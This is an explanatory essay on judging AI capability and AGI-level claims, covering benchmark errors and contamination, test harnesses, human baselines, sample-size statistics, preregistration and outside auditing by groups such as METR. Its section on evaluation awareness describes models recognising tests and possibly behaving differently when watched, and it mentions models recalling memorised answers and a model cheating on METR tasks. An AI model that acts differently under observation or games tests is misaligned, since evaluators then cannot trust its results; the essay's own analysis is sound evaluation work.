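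OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a model found hard, so the share that were flawed can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found made up about 16 per cent of the full 500. If no model could pass those fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent and had risen by only six points in six months, so the slowdown may have been due more to the test than to the models.

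The other reason was contamination, meaning that the test material was in the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or exact details of the problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, another model checked the worst cases for hints.

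A model that passes a fair problem has probably fixed the bug. If the problem is nearly impossible, though, a pass is probably a sign of contamination, meaning that the model has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the bug report didn't ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

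The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. That is a reason to check the audit but not to dismiss it, because OpenAI's own model was among the contaminated ones and anyone can look up the "get_annotation" problem.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it and withdrew the recommendation, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the tasks to be broken. Human engineers judged 249 to be broken, and OpenAI's final estimate was about 30 per cent.

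If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have gained at least ten points from broken tasks, because only 70 per cent are sound. Some of the tests were lenient enough for an incomplete repair to pass, and models may have passed others by guessing or from memory. So we can't correct the score by adding a few points for unfair failures, because some of the passes were unfair too. The first audit would have missed many of the unfair passes, since it looked only at problems that a model often failed.

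Unpublished questions are harder to leak, but they can still contain errors. FrontierMath consists mostly of unpublished problems, which Epoch AI developed with support from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June and addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

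According to a breakdown on the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. In the hardest tier, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed another seven. If right answers to all 19 of those problems had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 per cent on that tier.

The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's statements. This makes sense, because a wrong answer key lowers every good model's score. Someone comparing two models' mathematical ability could have used the old version without being badly misled. But levels of AGI usually depend on a threshold, such as 90 per cent or the median human score, and errors in the questions can put a system on the wrong side of it.

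Anyone can check public test questions for mistakes, but models can also train on them. Keeping the questions private reduces that risk but leaves fewer people able to check them. Test makers can publish a sample of the questions and let independent auditors inspect the rest. They can also write new questions of the same kind and difficulty from time to time. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a new set of questions similar to GSM8K, which probably means that some models had benefited from seeing the originals.

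### The conditions of the test

A score also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, and much smaller changes can also affect a score.

A model's score can depend on the prompt as well as on the ability being tested. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of the resulting rankings with those from HELM, an earlier project. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On four others, where the model had to write an answer that exactly matched a label, the average was only 0.25. HELM's prompts included worked examples and Desai and colleagues' didn't, so the models probably differed in how well they guessed the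 expected format. A model that writes "The capital is Paris" when the scoring program expects "Paris" gets no marks, even though its answer is correct. Only three models appeared in both projects, so the correlations are very rough, but Desai and colleagues were right to exclude the four benchmarks from their main analysis.

Tools can change which ability a test measures, since GSM8K also tests arithmetic if the model has no calculator.

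Extra computing can buy more attempts. If a system solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. One attempt will usually fail, but 64 independent attempts will produce at least one solution about 96 per cent of the time. Whether that counts as solving the problem depends on how the system picks the right attempt. If it is writing a formal proof, a proof checker can find the one that works, so 96 per cent is a fair measure of what the system can deliver. If it is writing legal advice, the client may not know which of the 64 letters to trust. Evaluators should therefore report the number of attempts, the cost and how they chose the final answer.

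In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety deals with part of this by testing every model in the same setup. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can't fix the benchmark's broken tasks.

### Which people, and with what help?

Claims about human-level ability need a human score for comparison, and that score also depends on the test conditions. Here are some invented results for a history test on which an AI system with web access scores 70 per cent.

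| People taking the test | Without web access | With web access |
|---|---|---|
| Representative sample of adults | 35% | 55% |
| History graduates | 65% | 80% |

The system had web access, so the fair comparisons are with people who had it too. Both are in the last column, and they show that the system beats typical adults but not graduates. A company could claim that its system had beaten the experts by comparing it with graduates who had no web access, but that comparison would be unfair because only the system could look things up. Neither typical adults nor graduates are the correct comparison group in general, so the evaluator has to say which she means by "human".

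Burnell and colleagues avoid both problems by giving people and systems the same tools and by specifying which adults take the tests. Time limits also matter. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the time limit on GPQA's human participants may have made the test harder for them in a way unrelated to science.

Conditions are equal when a person and a language model get the same information and the same kinds of help, and neither loses marks for something the test isn't supposed to measure. Other details can differ. For example, the person can read the question on a screen while the model receives it as chunks of text.

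### When a system can tell that it is a test

AI models can sometimes tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. When they can, the test may show how they behave when watched, just as a driving test shows how a learner drives with an examiner in the car.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They had models classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.92 for the human participants. The experiment shows that models can often make the distinction when asked, but it did not measure how often they do so unprompted. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

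Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real work, makes test results weaker evidence of how a system behaves in ordinary use. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a system will ask for help with a difficult tax return. If the system can't distinguish her test from real work, its behaviour in the test should be a good guide to its behaviour in real work. If it can, the two rates might differ, and running more tests of the same kind would make her estimate of the test rate more precise without revealing the difference.

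The problem is less serious for some abilities than for others. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. A system that recognises a test still has to prove the theorem, so a correct proof shows that it could do so under those conditions. But asking for help, admitting mistakes and persisting with a goal are tendencies as well as abilities. Several of the replacements for self-report in the earlier examples depend on these tendencies.

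Salaudeen and colleagues list unrealistic test conditions among the main threats to external validity. The obvious remedy is to make tests more like real work. An evaluator could take her tasks from actual tax returns, with the clients' permission, then compare the results with a sample of the system's ordinary work. She could also measure how well the system distinguishes her tasks from real ones and publish that figure beside the score. If the system can't tell them apart better than chance, readers have more reason to expect the score to hold outside the test.

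### Telling reflection from fluency

Even a clean, fair and realistic test of reflection might measure something else, most likely verbal fluency, because a well-written paragraph of self-criticism is more convincing than a clumsy one. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published the multitrait-multimethod design, which can be used to check for this kind of mistake. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare the correlations. Two measures of the same trait should correlate even if their methods differ, and more strongly than measures of different traits do, including those that share a method.

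Existing AI benchmarks often fail this kind of check. After dropping eight unsuitable benchmarks, Desai and colleagues compared how the other 48 ranked their models. Tests of reasoning correlated with tests of knowledge about as strongly as with other tests of reasoning. Whether two benchmarks were scored the same way predicted their agreement better than whether they were supposed to measure the same ability. When they separated benchmarks that use a language model as judge from all the others, sharing that format strongly predicted agreement, while sharing a target ability no longer predicted it.

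One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or just bad at reasoning. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were more like their rankings on reasoning tests than their rankings on other bias tests.

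An evaluator could apply the design to reflection by measuring both reflection and fluency in two ways. For reflection, she could count how many planted errors each system finds, with a penalty for false alarms, and have a judge model rate how reflective its written working is. For fluency, she could use an automatically marked test of filling in missing words, and have the same judge rate how well the system writes. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible sets of correlations across a large group of systems.

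| Measures compared | What they share | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors and judge's reflection rating | Trait | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Missing words and judge's fluency rating | Trait | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Planted errors and missing words | Method | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Judge's reflection and fluency ratings | Method | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Planted errors and judge's fluency rating | Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
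| Judge's reflection rating and missing words | Neither | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Result A is what we hope to see. The two measures of reflection correlate at 0.70, and neither correlates above 0.40 with a measure of fluency.

In result B, the judge's reflection rating correlates at only 0.30 with finding planted errors, but at 0.80 with the same judge's fluency rating. The reflection rating also correlates at 0.50 with the missing-words test, which doesn't involve the judge. The judge is probably giving high reflection ratings to systems that write well. An evaluator who had used only the judge would have credited those systems with the wrong ability.

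The planted-error test does better because it barely correlates with fluency, but it might measure knowledge of mathematics rather than reflection. To find out, a researcher would need to compare it with a test of mathematical knowledge and with another measure of reflection, such as whether a system hands over the questions it would get wrong.

*Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) examines a test in which an assessor model scores other models on nine cognitive dimensions. The assessor's taste in prose could influence all nine scores, so they may not be separate measurements. They should therefore be compared with results from tests that don't use a judge.

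Two measures of reflection may also show low agreement because finding an error in a worked solution and knowing which of your own answers are unreliable are different abilities. If so, both tests could be valid, and the mistake would be to treat reflection as a single level. Desai and colleagues make the same point about reasoning benchmarks, whose designers may have different but equally defensible concepts of reasoning in mind.

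High agreement can also mislead, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. If every correlation in the table were about 0.9, the evaluator couldn't tell reflection from fluency or from general improvement. Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for this, but suggest that later researchers subtract the general component. However, the subtraction can create negative correlations, as with Krakauer's comparison of language models.

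The evaluator could get clearer evidence by training a copy of one model to write more elegantly, without teaching it anything about finding mistakes, and then repeating all four measurements. Both fluency scores should rise. If the judge's reflection rating also rises, but the copy finds no more planted errors than before, she will know that the change in prose raised the rating.

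## How much evidence is enough to credit a level, and who should check it?

A test can measure the right ability and still be too short to show whether a system has it. Suppose a system answers 40 of 50 questions correctly. If the questions are independent and come at random from the kind the evaluator cares about, the uncertainty in the score is:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

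A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the score is 80 per cent, give or take 11 points. If the level requires 75 per cent, the system may be well above the cut-off or slightly below it. Using 200 questions would halve that margin to 5.5 points.

Showing high reliability takes much more evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, an evaluator needs 299 successes and no failures. If she decides beforehand to allow one failure, she needs 473 tasks. A system that succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time has only a 22 per cent chance of passing the 299-task test, so a single failure is weak evidence that a system succeeds less than 99 per cent of the time.

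A scale with many levels gives the evaluator more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each of ten level tests has a 5 per cent chance of crediting a level the system hasn't reached. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false credit is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Cutting each test's error rate to 0.5 per cent lowers that chance to about 5 per cent, but each test then needs more questions. The same calculation applies when a company tests ten versions of a model against one level and announces the version that passes.

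### Questions that come in groups

These calculations assume that every question is a separate piece of evidence, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 school maths problems translated into ten languages, making 2,500 questions. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably also fail it in Swahili, so the ten versions provide less evidence than ten different problems would.

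Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction that social scientists already use:

clustered standard error = √(ordinary standard error² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here n is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every pair of different questions from the same group, counted in both orders. If the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

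Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three tests. The last column is simple arithmetic on his figures.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM (maths) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |

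DROP has by far the most questions, but it is less precise than RACE-H because it asks so many of them about each passage.

Repeating the same questions makes a score more precise, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, asking every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

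Comparing two models also takes more questions than people might expect. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. Under Miller's illustrative assumptions, a test of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 13-point gap between two models if each answers every question once, or a 7.5-point gap if each answers every question ten times. A two-point gap on such a test could easily be due to chance.

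Software can now do most of this statistical work. *evalci* (2026) describes a free program that handles grouped questions, paired comparisons and multiple tests, using methods that are all decades old. But a confidence interval covers only chance variation in which questions were asked and how the system answered them. Burnell and colleagues also count poor tasks and doubtful construct validity as sources of uncertainty, and asking more questions of the same kind won't reduce either.

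### Half the time or four times in five?

The level a system reaches also depends on how often it has to succeed. In May 2026 METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success, but only 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent. METR estimates these figures by fitting a curve, which has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's two figures imply a k of about 0.84 for Mythos. If the same curve held at higher success rates, we would get the last two rows of this table.

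| Success rate required | Time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | At least 16 hours | METR |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | METR |
| 95% | About half an hour | Extrapolation |
| 99% | About 4 minutes | Extrapolation |

On these rough extrapolations, Mythos would meet a requirement to complete "tasks that take a person a day" if the required success rate were 50 per cent, but not if it were 80 per cent. A ladder that sets this requirement without giving a success rate therefore leaves it unclear whether Mythos qualifies.

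The 16-hour figure was also close to the limit of what METR could measure, because only five of its 228 tasks were that long. Completing all five would have shown only that a model's success rate on such tasks was probably above 55 per cent. The estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy". Lee explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it completes, but Opus could do some of the hardest ones.

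A system near a cut-off could also gain or lose a level because the statistical model changed, without any new tests. A March post from METR (2026) reports that most reasonable changes to the statistical model would lower recent 50 per cent time horizons, and that many would raise the 80 per cent ones.

METR has since extended its suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and published results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs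 useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Time horizons on real work seem to be much shorter. A later update from OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 per cent. Success also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent of jobs launching them.

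Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. His title goes too far, because the chart can be accurate for METR's own tasks. OpenAI's figures also cover whichever models its staff were using, on tasks that weren't designed as tests. But they are good evidence against assuming that a week-long horizon on a benchmark means a week of unsupervised work in an office. Horizons also vary by subject, and METR (2026) reported in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

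### What to fix before the test

An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the results can often get the level she hoped for. Before the test starts, she should therefore write down:

- the claim, including the kind of task and any people she will compare the system with
- the cut-off and the success rate it requires
- the harness, including its tools, budget and rules on cheating
- the number of questions and attempts, and how she will choose the final answer
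- the result that would refute the claim

Researchers call this preregistration. Medical journals expect it for clinical trials, because someone who measures twenty outcomes will probably find one that improved by chance.

Suppose a level requires 43 right answers out of 50, and a system's true success rate is 80 per cent. It will reach 43 about 19 per cent of the time. If its developer tries three harnesses, with new questions each time, and reports only the best result, the chance of a reported pass rises to 47 per cent, even if the harnesses make no difference.

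Harnesses affect scores. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 37 points apart although, as Business Standard notes, the model had not changed. The rules on cheating matter just as much. METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol by treating its cheating in three ways, and only deciding in advance how to treat cheating could stop someone from picking the most convenient result.

Agreeing in advance on what result would refute a claim is especially useful for levels such as reflection, because supporters can always say that a system reflected but performed poorly on that test. If they have accepted that a reflecting system should correct more mistakes than a vote among fresh attempts, they can't easily dismiss its failure to do so.

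Publishing the plan early could help developers train for the test. The evaluator can avoid this by leaving a sealed copy with someone else and opening it after the test. She can still report unexpected results, but should treat them as ideas for another test.

### Which standards bind anyone?

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, want AI testing to learn from the testing of cars and medicines. They ask for measures that reflect real use and are regularly improved, and for institutions with the money and authority to do the testing. One of their examples is the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, which helped doctors discover a heart problem after COVID-19 vaccination. Officials then changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

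Version numbers resolve most of the apparent conflict between improving a test regularly and fixing its cut-off in advance. An evaluator can keep the rules fixed within each version, improve them for the next, and say which version a system passed. The version matters because standards change. In Europe, for instance, the idea of a safe car now includes the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, so a car that passed an old test might fail a new one.

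Weidinger and colleagues also want evaluators to focus less on broad claims of "general intelligence" and more on particular tasks. Anyone who still wants to credit a level of AGI could partly follow this advice by breaking the level into narrower claims and testing each one.

Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, internal validity means the result is true of the test as it was run, external validity means it is a good guide to behaviour outside the test, and reproducibility means someone else can get the same result. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on benchmark evaluations in January 2026, covering how to choose what to measure, run the test and report the results.

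The European code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. But it carries more weight than most voluntary codes because signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. NIST isn't a regulator, so its guidance would bind a company only if the company agreed to follow it or a contract or another law required it.

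These rules are mostly about risk, and a company president doesn't have to meet any of them before announcing the AGI era at a press briefing.

### Letting outsiders in

A developer has reasons to interpret its own results generously, so an outsider should check them. The value of the outsider's verdict depends on what she can see, who pays her and whether she can publish unfavourable results. METR's work in 2026 shows how much these conditions can vary.

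| Work | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Review of Anthropic's rate of progress, August to October | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could remove non-public information |
| Evaluators working inside Anthropic, announced in October | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No prior approval, with limited redactions |

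The last arrangement followed a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in September called for AI companies to slow down and committed his own to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Redactions may cover customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. These terms are much better than those METR had for its test of Sol, and people can judge how well OpenAI keeps its promise by comparing its terms with them.

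Even when evaluators have better access, the public may still not see the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admits the redactions in its November report on Anthropic's progress require readers to trust its judgement more than is ideal. That report was separate from the October arrangement. METR estimated a doubling in speed but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

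The review was still useful. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could invite another evaluator next time. That isn't evidence that METR has softened a report, but it would be better if someone other than the company chose the evaluator and paid for the evaluation from a shared fund.

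Illinois requires audits of AI developers from 2028, so outside checks there will no longer depend entirely on a company's invitation. But an audit can confirm that a company followed its safety procedures without testing whether its model has reached any level, so the effect on claims about AGI will depend on what auditors have to examine. Aguilera Briones wants governments to go further and develop "definitional sovereignty", the ability to challenge, certify and revise definitions they would otherwise take from companies.

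### Cost, secrecy and delay

Outside checking can be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running the HELM benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. That is a lot for a university department but very little for a leading AI company. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher now uses $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, so $38,000 would cover about 16 days of that researcher's use.

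The objection is stronger for long tasks. If an evaluator needs 299 tasks and has to pay an expert to spend a week on each one for comparison, she needs almost six years of expert work. She could instead aim to show 95 per cent reliability rather than 99, which requires only 59 successes without a failure.

Companies also worry about giving away secrets. Sam McCandlish argues that the details would help competitors. That is a reasonable argument for hiding what is speeding up Anthropic's research, but a weak one for hiding a model's test scores, which reveal very little about how to build it. Where the evidence is sensitive, a second outside group could examine it and publish whether it agrees with the first.

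Checking also takes time: METR's review at Anthropic lasted about 11 weeks. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60 per cent in 11 weeks, so a slow evaluation may describe a model that the company has already replaced. Evaluators can reduce the delay by preparing tests before the model is ready. A company can still release a product while it waits for a verdict on AGI, without claiming the level.

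Dangerous abilities need a different rule. If a test can't show whether a model is able to break into a power company's network, an evaluator should not credit the ability, but should not treat the model as harmless either. A company that claims its model is safe should have to show that the model lacks the ability, just as a company claiming an achievement should have to show that its model has it.

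### Testing one level from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to sell a system to accountants and claims that the system knows when its answers are wrong. This claim is too vague to test, so the company and an outside evaluator agree on a narrower one. When the system answers tax questions from small businesses, it must flag at least 80 per cent of its wrong answers for a person to check, and no more than 10 per cent of its right ones. Without the second condition, the system could pass by flagging every answer.

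They also agree on a comparison with a second model, in case the system just flags questions that look difficult to anyone. The evaluator gives the second model the questions and the system's record on a practice set, but not its test answers. Both flag the same number of the system's answers, and the system has to catch more of its own mistakes than the second model does.

The plan requires 1,000 questions, each from a different client's file to avoid groups of related questions. The system gets one attempt at each, in the harness that accountants will use. Any answer it takes from the answer key counts as wrong and unflagged. Two accountants write the key independently, and a third settles their disagreements. The evaluator leaves a copy of the plan with another organisation, then chooses the questions and runs the test herself.

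There are three possible verdicts:

- **Credit** if both 95 per cent intervals lie entirely on the right side of their cut-offs, and the system beats the second model by more than chance would easily explain.
- **Refusal** if either interval lies entirely on the wrong side.
- **Not shown** in every other case.

A system has to meet every condition, so adding conditions doesn't increase the risk of false credit. That risk grows only when a system has several separate chances to pass.

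Here are invented results for three systems, each of which gets 800 questions right and 200 wrong.

| System | Wrong answers flagged | 95% interval | Right answers flagged | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 174 (87%) | 82–92% | 56 (7%) | 5–9% | Credit, if it beats the second model |
| B | 164 (82%) | 77–87% | 56 (7%) | 5–9% | Not shown |
| C | 190 (95%) | 92–98% | 240 (30%) | 27–33% | Refusal |

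System C catches the most mistakes, but it would send accountants hundreds of right answers to check.

Of the 200 mistakes, system A and the second model both catch 108, only A catches 66, and only the second model catches 12. That gives A 174 in total and the second model 120. A's lead is 27 percentage points, with an interval from about 19 to 35, so the evaluator credits the level. The credit covers only this version of the system, in this harness, on this kind of tax question.

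Errors in the answer key could have changed that verdict. If the accountants had wrongly marked 2 per cent of A's right answers as wrong, A would have seemed to make 216 mistakes and flag about 175 of them. Its rate would have fallen to 81 per cent, with an interval from 76 to 86, and the verdict would have been "not shown". The evaluator should therefore have someone check the key before she sees the results. If she checked only the answers that counted against A, she would miss any errors that had helped it.

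System B may well meet the standard, since the best estimate of its rate is above 80 per cent. But if its true rate is 82 per cent, she would need about 1,400 wrong answers to show that it is above 80, and she would have to ask roughly 7,000 questions to get them. The company may decide that improving the system is cheaper than running that test. The new version would need new questions, because the company's computers have already processed the old ones.
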